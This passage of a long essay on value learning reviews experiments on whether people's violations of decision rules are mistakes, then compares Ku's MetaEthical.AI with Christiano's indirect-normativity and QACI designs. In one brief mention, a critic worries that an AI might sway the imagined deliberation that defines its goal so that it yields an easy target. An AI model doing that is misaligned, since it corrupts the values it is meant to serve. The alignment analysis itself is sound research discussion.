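The sure-thing principle is closely related to *independence*, the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, should not change which one you prefer. *Branch independence* is a narrower rule, under which replacing the part two lotteries share should not change your choice. Choosing A and D breaks it directly. Under *transitivity*, anyone who prefers A to B and B to D should prefer A to D. *Dominance* requires preferring one lottery to another if it gives at least as good a chance of winning any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amount. For example, if ticket 11 in D paid $4 million instead of $5 million, nobody should prefer that version to the original.

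### Arguments on both sides

Slovic and Tversky's 1974 experiment had only 29 subjects and used imaginary prizes. Each subject read an argument for the position they had not taken, then chose again. Breaking the sure-thing principle remained the most common response. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a second experiment, in which people read both arguments before choosing. They rated the argument against independence as more convincing, but most of them chose in line with independence. An observer who wanted to know their considered view would have to decide whether to trust the ratings or the choices.

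Economists at the University of Osnabrück repeated the first experiment online with 147 subjects and real money. The 60 subjects who broke the sure-thing principle at first read Savage's argument, and 32 (53%) then chose in line with it. The other 87, who had respected the principle, read Allais's argument, and 31 (36%) switched to his pattern. Afterwards, 61 people broke the principle, one more than before.

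The kind of violation changed, however. At first, violations were split fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its reverse (choosing B and C in the example above). Afterwards, 50 people showed Allais's pattern and only 11 showed the reverse. This is partly because nobody read an argument for the reverse pattern. But people did not simply accept whatever they read, since Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers than Allais's did.

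Testing only Savage's argument would have made it look as if many people were correcting mistakes, while testing only Allais's would have made it look as if people were realising they had been too rigid. This is a small, measured example of the problem Shah conceded about moral arguments, that people's considered views can depend on which convincing argument they happen to hear.

### Rules that people endorse and then break

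In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) relied on each person's own opinion of a rule instead of an argument from the experimenter. Their 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw rules as diagrams in which coloured circles stood for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let the rule determine a choice or to make the choice themselves, knowing that the decision could affect their pay.

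Four of the six standard rules were transitivity, dominance, independence and branch independence. The fifth, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires that if you pick one lottery out of three, you still pick it when one of the others is removed. The sixth, *consistency*, requires you to choose the same way when the same pair comes up again. To check whether people would agree to anything that looked like a rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck added the opposite of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A".

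Subjects endorsed the standard rules about 85% of the time and their opposites about 10% of the time. They then made 33 lottery choices, which the researchers selected because people often break the rules in them. Endorsing a rule did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who endorsed a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who hadn't endorsed it.

In the last stage, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had endorsed and their choices. For example, someone might have picked a 20% chance of $10 over both a 40% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $7, but picked the 40% chance of $6 when the 20% chance of $7 wasn't offered. Subjects could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

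| Rule | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Consistency | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
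| All six opposites | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

When people resolved a conflict with a standard rule, they sided with the rule 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations are mistakes. They explicitly assume that the later decision counts for more because the person making it can see both the rule and how it applies. In Armstrong's terms, this is a normative assumption, and a fairly modest one, since the person chose the rule herself.

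The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret. Tiredness may explain some of them. In a version of the experiment where declining a rule cost $1, which led to more conflicts, subjects left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved and 65% of their last. But a person may also leave a conflict unresolved because she thinks the rule is right in general and her choice was right in this case.

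A follow-up with 500 people online weakens the conclusion for independence. When people's choices conflicted with a rule they had endorsed, they changed the choices to fit the rule in 31% of cases, both for independence and for its opposite. If people are equally willing to change their choices to fit a rule designed to be unappealing, the changes they make to fit independence are weak evidence that they value it.

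The people who seemed best at reflecting were also not the most likely to make these corrections. Nielsen and Rehbeck gave the online subjects a test of questions that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence more often than they dropped independence (36% and 17%), while those who scored above average did both about equally often (27% and 30%).

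### Which rules people return to

In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data and then ran a new experiment. Nielsen and Rehbeck had counted every conflict separately, which gave more weight to people with many conflicts and to rules with many questions. Bayle and colleagues corrected for this and looked at each rule on its own. They found that people sided with the standard rule reliably more often than with its opposite only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives.

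For some of the other rules, there was too little data to tell. Consistency had the highest rate of correction, but only 5% of subjects had endorsed its opposite, which left seven conflicts for comparison. The result for dominance is more troubling, because in 7 of the 16 conflicts with its opposite, subjects switched to the worse lottery. They are unlikely to have wanted a smaller chance of winning, so they had probably misunderstood the opposite rule, and others may have misunderstood dominance itself.

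The new experiment tested the rule about irrelevant alternatives on 451 people online. They again favoured the rule over its opposite, but left most of their violations uncorrected. Of the 451, 78% endorsed the rule and 51% endorsed its opposite, so at least 29% endorsed both. People who had endorsed and broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite. In the original laboratory data, these figures were 71% and 17%.

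Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people rarely correct violations of independence. People may reject the rule, or it may be so complicated that they don't see they have broken it, even when someone points this out. The revision data fit both explanations, but an error model should treat the two cases differently. It should leave the choices alone if people reject the rule, and may correct them if people would accept the rule once they understood it.

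### Confronting people with their own inconsistencies

Benjamin and colleagues tried to make the rules easy enough to understand without an explanation. They asked 596 Cornell students to imagine investing for retirement. In one version, the first choice, at age 35, was between $100,000 a year for certain and a risky portfolio. If the portfolio did well, the next choice, at 50, was between $150,000 for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it did badly, the choice was between $72,000 for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

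The students faced the same underlying choices in seven formats, such as a full decision tree, a single branch, or a plain list of the final chances. Under expected utility theory, the format should not matter. Whenever two answers conflicted, the program showed them together and asked whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. Students could keep both answers, change one, or reverse both. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them repeated the whole procedure.

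Among students who returned, the rate of inconsistency between formats fell from 22.4% at the start of the first session to 8.4% at the end of the second. Breaches of transitivity fell from 38.1% of possible cases to 5.3%. The program also asked students to reconsider pairs of answers that already agreed. They changed these only 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for answers that conflicted, so being asked to reconsider was not enough on its own to make them change their answers.

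Reconsidering did not reduce violations of one rule, which says that your choices at 50 should be the same whether you consider them alone or as part of a plan that also includes the choice at 35. Students broke this rule in 13.9% of cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suspected that turning down a safe income at 35 changes what feels like a loss later, which in their model would make people bolder. But about as many students became more cautious as became bolder. The experiment did not identify any reason some people may have had for treating the two situations differently.

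The students' explanations help distinguish correcting errors from changing values. When they revised an inconsistent answer, they said 45.7% of the time that they had made a mistake when they first chose, and another 38.4% of the time that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both as support for the rule, but students report an error only in the first case. In the second, they describe a new preference, which an observer trying to infer their present values should attribute to them only under a standard of reflection that allows preferences to change in that way.

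The revised answers were only slightly more stable than the original ones. Among students who faced the same sums of money in both sessions, 72.5% of original answers and 77.7% of revised answers matched across the sessions. We might have expected a larger rise if reconsidering had uncovered settled preferences.

### Violations that people stand by

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had favoured the rules. Next to absurd opposites, the standard rules may have looked better than they would alone, and nothing suggested why anyone might want to break them. The researchers tested dominance, transitivity, consistency and branch independence on 237 people in Bonn, mainly students, without any opposites. They also presented the lotteries in a way that let people see what they might regret. In one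 question, the computer drew a number from 1 to 100:

| Lottery | 1–18 | 19–38 | 39–80 | 81–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first gives a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%, so the first dominates. But if the draw is above 80, someone who took the first gets nothing and knows that the second would have paid €30. A person who hates such regret might prefer the second. Just over half of the subjects chose a dominated lottery at least once. In a separate group of 112 people who saw only a list of prizes and chances for each lottery, nobody did. That layout removed the reason for regret but also made the better lottery obvious, so the comparison does not show which of these effects mattered.

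Everyone then reviewed all their decisions, whether or not they conflicted. Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and changing her choices to fit it, and intentional if she ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations that fit either definition were intentional.

The word "intentional" may be too strong. People can decline to let a rule choose for them without rejecting the rule, and Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who expects to follow a rule anyway has no strong reason to select it. In the group who saw plain lists, the consistency test offered the same two lotteries twice. More than a quarter of the group chose differently the second time, and 71% of the classifiable violations counted as intentional. A person who found the two lotteries equally good, and so saw no need to change anything,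 would get this label without having rejected any principle.

### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement is about whom to count. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it. Herweg and colleagues included people who had never endorsed the rule, but also reported results without them. The table gives the share of violations that count as mistakes under each analysis, leaving out cases that fit neither description.

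| Rule | Nielsen and Rehbeck, endorsers only | Herweg and colleagues, endorsers only | Herweg and colleagues, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 58% | 87% | 55% |
| Transitivity | 93% | 57% | 27% |
| Consistency | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Branch independence | 100% | 38% | 9% |

Leaving out the people who had not endorsed a rule raises the share of mistakes by about 30 percentage points for every rule. Excluding them makes sense if we want to know whether people live up to principles they accept, but we have to include everyone to know whether an AI may assume that a stranger who breaks a rule has made a mistake.

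Large gaps remain even among endorsers. The chance to see possible regrets probably doesn't explain them, because Herweg and colleagues found similar results with the plain lists for transitivity, consistency and branch independence. The wording may have mattered, since Nielsen and Rehbeck spoke of "rules" and explained how a subject's choices broke them, while Herweg and colleagues spoke of "choice assistants" and only mentioned what the assistant would have chosen. They also showed all the choices relevant to a rule together, so a person could see that she had broken it repeatedly.

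The lotteries differed as well. Bayle and colleagues note that in two of Nielsen and Rehbeck's three tests of transitivity, one option was clearly better, so a violation was probably a lapse of attention that anyone would want to fix. Some samples are also tiny. The 100% figure for branch independence, the rule that the Allais choices break, comes from only 12 corrected conflicts.

### Using the results in an error model

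These experiments can still improve an error model for risky choices. An observer who sees someone make circular choices has fairly good reason to expect that she would want to fix them if she noticed the circularity. The observer should be much less confident that someone would want to change Allais-type choices, such as those many of Ellis and Huang's subjects made. A cautious observer would give substantial probability both to a mistake and to a real concern with certainty or regret, and would ask the person when the difference mattered.

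An observer can know that someone has made a mistake without knowing how to correct it. A person who chose A and D and agrees that this was an error can become consistent by switching from D to C, the cautious choice, or from A to B, the bold one. The sure-thing principle permits both. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic shift in their students' average aversion to risk after they reconsidered, but estimated that the random variation around it shrank by about 70%. This supports treating part of the noise in softmax choice as error that people would remove if they had the chance. But the estimate assumes that people's real preferences fit a standard form of expected utility, so it counts every departure from that form as noise.

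Some of the corrections may have been attempts to please the experimenter. People rarely changed answers that already agreed, which is some evidence against this, but a person who sees two conflicting answers side by side can easily guess that something is wrong. Experiments that never mention a rule provide better evidence. Benjamin and colleagues describe one in which Breig and Feldman let people revise some of their earlier choices. A measure of how well the choices fitted expected utility, with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.68 to 0.76. People therefore correct some choices without any hint about what to correct, though much of the inconsistency remains.

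The reflection in these experiments was also brief. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online subjects took about half a minute to begin responding to a conflict, and Benjamin and colleagues' students spent only a couple of hours on the whole task over two sessions. Nobody slept on a decision, talked to someone who had lived with its consequences, or tried out an alternative. Most subjects were students, and the real prizes were small.

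The greater difficulty in applying the results to a smoker is that all these rules are about consistency. A woman who smokes every evening, and would do so whatever other options she had, breaks none of them. If she is mistaken, it is about how bad the illness would be or how much she would miss the cigarettes, and she could be consistently wrong about both.

### Conversations that prompt reflection

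A conversation can raise considerations that no consistency rule covers. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) introduces a system that helps a person work out what she means by a value and then learns to apply it for her. She comments on a few varied examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model suggests which features seem to be guiding her judgements and others she might consider, and she explains why each does or doesn't matter to her.

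The system then asks about the example it is least sure of. If the language model gives probability p₁ to the person approving of an example and p₀ to her disapproving, its uncertainty is

U = 1 − |p₁ − p₀|.

The system would ask about an example with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, which has an uncertainty of 0.9, before one with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, which has an uncertainty of 0.1. Finally, the language model uses the whole conversation to judge new examples on the person's behalf.

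Blair and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In the first, 21 participants judged whether a character gathering apples on a small grid, where each orchard had an owner, was behaving respectfully. In the second, nine participants decided whether a self-driving car should stay on course or swerve when either choice could harm someone. After the conversation, each participant judged 50 scenarios. The system predicted these judgements 9–12% more accurately than a version that collected comments on examples without the reflective dialogue. The system ran on GPT-3.5, a very old model, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of what current systems could do.

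The accuracy figure also can't show whether the conversation revealed the participants' values or changed them. Suppose the language model asks whether it matters who owns the orchard, and a participant who had never thought about ownership decides that it does. She will then judge the 50 scenarios partly by ownership, and the system will predict her judgements well because it gave her the idea. She might be grateful for the suggestion, but she might also have settled on a different feature if the system had mentioned that one first. Armstrong wanted to keep hypothetical questions short for this reason. A useful test would give several groups different suggestions and check whether their judgements still agreed.

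Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection Before Action*, studied decisions closer to the smoker's. Forty people each wrote to a chatbot about a topic they chose from working part-time or full-time, having children, buying or renting a home, and moving to a new place. To avoid steering anyone, the researchers kept the chatbot passive except for introducing the topic and encouraging detail. They then measured how many of seven aspects, such as feelings and other people's perspectives, each person had considered, and how fully they had developed each one.

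Some people touched briefly on many aspects, while others kept returning to one. People also rated their own reflections as broader and deeper than they scored on the researchers' measure. The measure may be too strict, because it covers only what people typed, and someone who has thought about having children for ten years may not type all of that thinking into a chat. It also depends on a view of what good reflection includes. But if people overestimate how thoroughly they have thought something through, an AI cannot safely rely on them to say when they are done. In Blair and colleagues' full procedure, the reflective part of the conversation ends when the person confirms that her view has stopped changing, and the smoker might confirm this after considering only the effect on her lungs.

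## Two complete designs: computing the rational self and running the deliberation

None of these experiments followed a person until she had finished reflecting. Two designs try to define exactly what her final answer would be, so that an AI could work it out or estimate it without waiting for her. June Ku's MetaEthical.AI reads a person's values and her standards for revising them from her brain, then computes the values those standards would lead her to. Paul Christiano's design models the person thinking for a very long time in good conditions and takes her conclusion as the definition of what she wants, rather than looking for hidden values.

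### The inputs to MetaEthical.AI

Ku presented the design in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019) and wrote it as code in setlX, a programming language based on set theory. The program takes as input a causal model of the world and the adult brains in it, and assumes unlimited computation. A causal model, as the computer scientist Judea Pearl defines it, lists variables and how each depends on others, so it can be used to predict the effects of changing one.

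These inputs go beyond the behaviour that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers, but the program still needs a rule for labelling parts of a brain as beliefs or desires.

Suppose the smoker's brain were simple enough to describe completely. After dinner, she lights a cigarette if one signal is stronger than another. The first has a strength of 5 and the second a strength of 4, so she smokes. The first signal grows with the time since her last cigarette, and the second with what she has read about lung disease. When she thinks back over the evening, a separate circuit weakens the first signal slightly if she smoked after planning not to.

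### Charity and the choice of a decision algorithm

The program first looks for a *decision algorithm*, a description of the brain in terms of beliefs, preferences and choices. Ku's outline, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, requires a function f that translates brain states into states of the decision algorithm. For any brain state b, one can let the brain run and then translate the result, or translate b first and then let the algorithm run. Both routes must lead to the same decision:

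f(brain(b)) = algorithm(f(b)).

Many algorithms could pass this test, so Ku adds more criteria. The algorithm should compress the brain's workings, which means predicting them from a much shorter description. It should be ambitious, explaining as much of the brain as possible. It should also have coherent probabilities and choose what serves its utilities, including the utilities it assigns to ways of deciding. These last two requirements amount to *charity*, the philosophical principle of interpreting people so that their thoughts and actions make as much sense as possible.

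Five explanations of the evening cigarette show how the criteria work:

| Explanation | What the signals mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighing | She values smoking at 5 and her health at 4, and picks the larger | Short, and she is rational |
| Mirror image | She dislikes smoking by 5 and abstaining by 4, and picks what she dislikes more | Equally short, but she is irrational |
| Reflex | Nothing, because she has no preferences | Explains none of her choices |
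| Greedy | Nothing separately, because she wants whatever she does | She is rational, but the explanation has to list what she does |
| Compulsion | She values only her health, and a craving of strength 5 overrides her | Short, but she fails every evening |

Charity rules out the mirror-image explanation, which simplicity could not do, and ambition rules out the reflex explanation. The greedy explanation satisfies charity because it makes her perfectly rational, but it compresses poorly here because it replaces a simple comparison with a list. Armstrong and Mindermann could write the greedy explanation briefly by pointing to her policy. Ku's criterion requires a short description of how the brain works, so pointing to the brain would achieve no compression. The compression advantage over the greedy explanation might be smaller in a real brain, which is much less tidy.

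Charity also favours weighing over compulsion, although both explanations fit the same brain and behaviour. Favouring weighing in effect means assuming that a signal that steers her like a desire is a desire, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong's sense. Someone who thinks addiction bypasses a person's will could accept that assumption for nearly every signal in her brain and reject it for this one.

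The criteria also need relative weights. Suppose the compulsion explanation takes 990 bits and 60% of her choices are rational under it, while the weighing explanation takes 1,000 bits and 99% are rational. The weighing explanation is better only if each extra percentage point of rationality is worth more than about a quarter of a bit, and we can't learn whether it is from the brain.

In a later discussion of the design, a critic imagined a being that knew the position of every particle in a person's brain. The being could predict her better than any psychologist without mentioning desires, so the critic asked for whom the decision algorithm was a better explanation. The critic would want to tell such a being to interpret people by the standards they use to interpret each other, which is close to Armstrong's proposal. Ku thinks that physical states count as desires when they play the right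 role, and that desires are therefore real features of the brain.

### What the smoker's values are about

An AI that has found a utility of 4 for health still needs to know what "health" refers to. Ku starts with sense data, which refer to their own occurrence, and builds other meanings by combining them logically and causally. When the smoker feels a tightness in her chest, the simplest content is "this feeling". If she also reasons about what produces the feeling, the program can attribute to her the content "the cause of this feeling", which refers to something in her lungs.

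How an AI would help her depends on whether her utility concerns only the tightness in her chest or its cause. A drug that numbed her chest would completely satisfy a utility that concerned only the tightness, but it would do nothing about the cause and might hide a disease.

The critic doubted that the inside of a brain is enough to determine such meanings, and gave the example of a thermostat. The same metal spring and switch can be connected to a heater or an air conditioner, so nobody can tell which temperature it regulates towards without looking at the outside wiring. Ku replied that such a simple system refers only to its own sensory states, but that a brain can refer to outside things because it reasons about causes, and an explanation that includes those causes predicts its workings better. On this account, the smoker has a concept of lung damage because of how she thinks, and the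 world determines what the concept refers to.

### Weighting the people she could become

Ku defines a person's rational utility function as the one her decision algorithm would reach if it made better decisions about what to value and how to decide, while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. Ku first tried to extract a person's criteria for these decisions and apply them directly, but concluded that brains are too messy for this. The final version simulates every possible continuation of the person and combines their utility functions. Continuations get more weight if they do better by her own higher-order criteria, keep what Ku calls her *agential identity*, and are more likely to happen.

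A person loses agential identity when her values change for some reason other than satisfying those criteria, such as noise, bias or mere association. In the smoker's toy brain, the third circuit supplies a criterion by favouring a way of deciding that gives the craving less influence.

Suppose she has only four continuations, and we multiply the three factors to get each one's weight:

| Continuation | Criteria met | Identity | Likelihood | Weight | Share of total |
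|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews her evenings and prefers to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.162 | 54% |
| Reviews her evenings and prefers to smoke only on Fridays | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.072 | 24% |
| Never reviews anything and prefers to smoke every evening | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.060 | 20% |
| Sees a terrifying film and prefers to stop | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.006 | 2% |

If the continuations simply vote, stopping beats smoking on Fridays by 56% to 44%. Prediction alone would favour smoking every evening, because she is most likely to carry on as before. A small change in the probabilities can reverse the vote. If the two continuations in which she reviews her evenings were equally likely, at 0.15 each, smoking on Fridays would win by 57% to 43%.

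The design thus takes its standard of reflection from the person. The film counts for little because the fear it causes does not come from her own criteria for changing her mind. If her criteria included letting vivid facts move her, the same change could count as an improvement. Her craving can also lose its influence at this stage, even though it counted as a desire under charitable interpretation.

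But if she has few views about how to decide, the design has little basis for favouring some continuations over others. Without the third circuit, all four continuations would meet her criteria equally well. The one in which she smokes every evening would then have 67% of the weight, and the result would come close to imitating her.

In the discussion of the outline, a commenter objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that people's distortions are much of what makes them unique. Ku answered that a distortion is any change of values that a person's higher-order criteria do not govern, so the test does not compare everyone with the same ideal. If one of a person's criteria is mistaken, only her other criteria can override it. Ku unofficially guesses that most people's criteria amount to some form of reflective equilibrium, but the program does not assume this.

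Finally, the program translates each person's rational utilities into utilities for events in the world, so that it can compare people who have different concepts. It then chooses a compromise between these utilities, which Ku likens to a centre of gravity.

### Objections to Ku's design

One reader asked how many scientific breakthroughs it would take before anyone could "map each brain to its rational self's values", a phrase from a comment in the code. Ku replied that the only uncomputable part was Kolmogorov complexity, which a finite approximation could replace. Everything else could in principle run, though it might take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones, because code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one.

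Another reader compared the design to AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody can build but researchers use as a standard. Ku had made the same comparison. In Ku's view, a practical AI would estimate people's values from ordinary data but would need an accurate concept of what it was estimating. That is a reasonable defence of an idealised definition, but it does not explain how anyone could tell whether an estimate was close.

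A more specific objection led to a change. The outline's utilities only rank outcomes, and a reader asked how the AI would choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the best or worst. If the smoker ranks stopping first, smoking only on Fridays second and smoking every evening last, her ranking doesn't determine whether smoking on Fridays is better than a coin toss between the other two. That depends on whether it is nearly as good as stopping or nearly as bad as smoking every evening. Ku called this a "nice catch" and agreed that the utilities should cover lotteries as well as outcomes.

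The same reader noticed that the compromise depends on how finely one divides outcomes. Splitting "Fridays" into "Fridays indoors" and "Fridays outdoors" adds a step to the ranking between stopping and smoking every evening, which makes those two options seem further apart. Ku answered that the first version assumes a correct list of outcomes, perhaps from the AI's model of the world.

A deeper worry is that the program would faithfully apply a mistaken theory. One critic preferred Christiano's approach because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. Ku accepted that the design might be brittle, and suggested having the AI check whether people's concept of "ought" matches the theory in the program. Ideally, the theory could also revise itself, and people would examine the AI's reasoning on this and other philosophical problems. These checks could catch a theory that clearly conflicts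 with how people use "ought", but they would be less likely to catch a mistake in the account of meaning, because the first check relies on that account.

### Letting the person work it out

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) gave what he believed was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. A later blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, summarises the steps: to make a mathematical model of a human brain, to specify an environment in which the modelled brain will spend centuries reflecting on what is good, and to define U as the utility function it finally chooses.

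The AI can pursue this goal without running the simulation. The blog post compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but hard to compute exactly. A mathematician can still estimate that number, and an AI could likewise reason about what the person would probably conclude. In discussions of the proposal, a critic worried that the AI might influence the imagined deliberation so that it produced an easy goal. Another participant suggested that the deliberation should take no input from the AI, at least until the people inside understood enough to let the AI in safely.

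In a comment under *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano distinguished two ideas in the proposal. The first, which he considered dispensable, was to model a person by isolating her and finding the simplest model that fits her observed inputs and outputs. He thought the more important idea was "explicit" extrapolation, which means looking at what she would actually do in a favourable environment.

The simplest model also has problems. *Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) warns that if the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour might essentially be that description, which isn't specific to that person. Another worry was that a slightly faulty copy of a mind would produce nonsense. Christiano replied that this makes a person easier to specify, because observations quickly rule out faulty models. That works for faults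 that show up in everyday life, but a fault that appeared only after the smoker had spent ten years in a simulation might not affect anything we could observe beforehand.

This approach avoids having to separate values from mistakes in her present behaviour. Her policy already includes her verdict after centuries of thought, since that is what she would say in an unusual situation. But someone has to choose the situation, and that choice requires normative assumptions.

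### A judgement that further thought would not change

Christiano's *Implementing our considered judgment* replaces the centuries of thought with a network of short deliberations. The person spends a few days on a question, with a computer, experiments and friends to consult. She can also ask an oracle J any other question and immediately get her considered judgement, meaning what she would have concluded after spending the same few days on that question.

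Let R[J] be the answers she gives when she can consult J. Her judgement is fully considered if

J = R[J],

which means that further reflection would not change any of her answers. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some J satisfies this equation, provided that answers can be random.

To decide whether to quit, the smoker could ask how much she would miss cigarettes after a year, what her risk of disease is, and what she had failed to consider. She could ask more questions while answering any of these. Christiano shows the power of this method with chess. To find out whether White can win from some position, a player asks the same question about every position one move later, and so on until checkmate. If she handles draws carefully, she can judge the game perfectly even though she never looks more than one move ahead.

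But the equation can have more than one solution. Suppose the smoker would decide to quit if she expected to be happy without cigarettes, and would expect to be happy if she had decided to quit, because she adapts well to decisions she believes in. Then "quit" and "happy" support each other, and so do "don't quit" and "unhappy". Further reflection would change neither pair of answers, and the definition doesn't determine which pair is hers.

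Christiano considers a much worse solution, an answer V that spreads like a virus by persuading whoever reads it to answer their own question with V too. If every answer were V, reflection would never change anything. He thinks this extreme case is unlikely because people can answer some questions directly. But he expects unexpected answers with harmful effects to become more plausible when questions refer back to each other or when the person searches through huge numbers of options. If close checking could not prevent this, he would avoid circular questions.

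He compares the problem to computing with unreliable hardware, where error correction helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and each check fixes half of the wrong answers and spoils 1% of the right ones. One check lowers the error rate to 10.8%, and repeated checks bring it down to about 2%. If each check fixed only 5% of the wrong answers and spoiled 5% of the right ones, repeated checks would raise the error rate towards 50%. These figures assume that errors are independent, but if the smoker has a blind spot, the versions of her doing the checking will have it too.

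### Running it with a predictor

Christiano describes how a powerful prediction algorithm could approximate J. For 99% of questions, the algorithm predicts what the person would have answered. For the other 1%, it also generates a training question, which the person spends a few days answering, consulting the algorithm as she works. The algorithm learns from a log of her answers. If its predictions are perfect, J equals R[J], as the definition requires.

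In his first version, the training questions were random strings of text. Almost all such strings are meaningless, so a predictor could be right about 99.999% of them and wrong about every question that mattered. In the second version, the predictor generates training questions that resemble the ones people ask it. It learns which questions come up from half of the log entries, and the answers from the other half.

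Tamsin Leake and Julia Persson developed the mathematics of a related plan called QACI in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*. The plan starts from a real occasion when a person received a computer file and later returned an answer. The AI's goal depends on what she would have answered if the file had contained a different question. In her answer, she can request another round with a new question, so a short interval can grow into a long deliberation.

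### The errors a deliberation inherits

Christiano objects to his own view that a four-year-old with access to her own considered judgement would still have poor views on political economy, and that a wiser being might say the same about adults. He thinks adults have a good chance of being capable enough to avoid this problem, because they know to ask how they should approach a question and a few days is long enough to use the answer. He finds this most convincing in simple domains such as mathematics. For values, we have no clear test of whether an adult's method works.

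Ku mainly objects that the approach simulates the whole person, including the biases that interfere with reasoning. The simulated person might grow wiser, but she might also keep her moral blind spots, slowly go mad in her strange surroundings, or develop values that no longer reflect the original person's. Ku considers safeguards against these outcomes a poor substitute for understanding what good reasoning is and extrapolating only that.

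Even the choice of what to simulate affects the result. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger, which makes people less charitable and worse at analysis but may also underlie their empathy. For the smoker, the corresponding choice is whether to simulate her nicotine dependence. If we include it, she begins her centuries of reflection in withdrawal, but if we leave it out, we have already decided that the craving is not part of the person whose values we want. The post also raises the questions of whose brain to use, at what point in their life to start, what the environment should be and how long the simulation should last. According to the post, people have thought about right and wrong for thousands of years but have no useful intuitions about how long to run a simulation.

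These choices would not matter if the right values stood out so clearly that any thinker would eventually find them, but the post presents this as too uncertain to bet the future on. If the person instead settles on a good but imperfect utility function, an AI that maximises it could produce a very different world from the one that scores highest under the right function.

Freedom to edit one's own mind can also damage deliberation. A commenter on Christiano's work imagined someone who wants to make himself completely certain that God exists before thinking any further. He can't do this in ordinary life, and after more thought he realises that it would have been a mistake. In a simulation that let him edit his mind, he could do it on the first day. The smoker might similarly begin by deleting her taste for cigarettes, and then find no reason to question the decision. Forbidding such changes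 would protect her, but someone else would have to judge which changes are dangerous.

Christiano later revised the proposal to use real people instead of distant simulated ones. Each person delegates to someone in a slightly better position to judge, who lives in the real world under an AI's protection. The chain ends with people who can say how they want their future to go. He wanted them to resemble the people who would actually live in that future, partly because very strange people would be hard for an AI to predict. But someone at the end of the chain may realise that something in her past went wrong and not want to report it, because with a better past she would never have existed. Christiano wrote that it was not clear how to handle this.

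### The same smoker in both designs

In Christiano's design, the smoker enters a quiet house with a library, friends to talk to and as much time as she wants. She might come to prefer stopping, or Fridays only. If she watches the terrifying film in the first week, she might follow that continuation instead. Ku's program would give that continuation 2% of the weight, but in Christiano's design its influence shrinks only if she notices that the film has distorted her judgement.

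On the other hand, Christiano's design doesn't have to interpret her craving, so it can't get the interpretation wrong. If the compulsion explanation is right, Ku's program has misclassified a craving as a desire, and its later steps may not correct the error. In the quiet house, she decides for herself whether the craving is hers, with the advantage of knowing what it feels like.

The same difference applies to rationality. Charity rewards coherent probabilities and the pursuit of a utility function, so Ku has to settle some questions about rational choice in advance. Christiano, in *Indirect decision theory*, says he is not convinced that people can't delegate such questions to an AI. Suppose the smoker has no fixed rate for trading health against friendship, as in Benavoli and colleagues' example. Ku's program would look for utilities that rank them anyway, whereas in Christiano's design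 she could conclude that neither comes first. (The AI would then need instructions for acting on such an answer, which a utility function would have supplied.)

Each design could include something like the other. The smoker might study Ku's theory in the house and eventually adopt it, and the house is one of the possible continuations that Ku's program covers. The designs differ in whom they rely on to recognise good reasoning. Ku's is better for a person with serious blind spots but sensible standards, while Christiano's is safer for someone who reasons well but whose brain does not fit Ku's theory.

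### Predicting slow judgements

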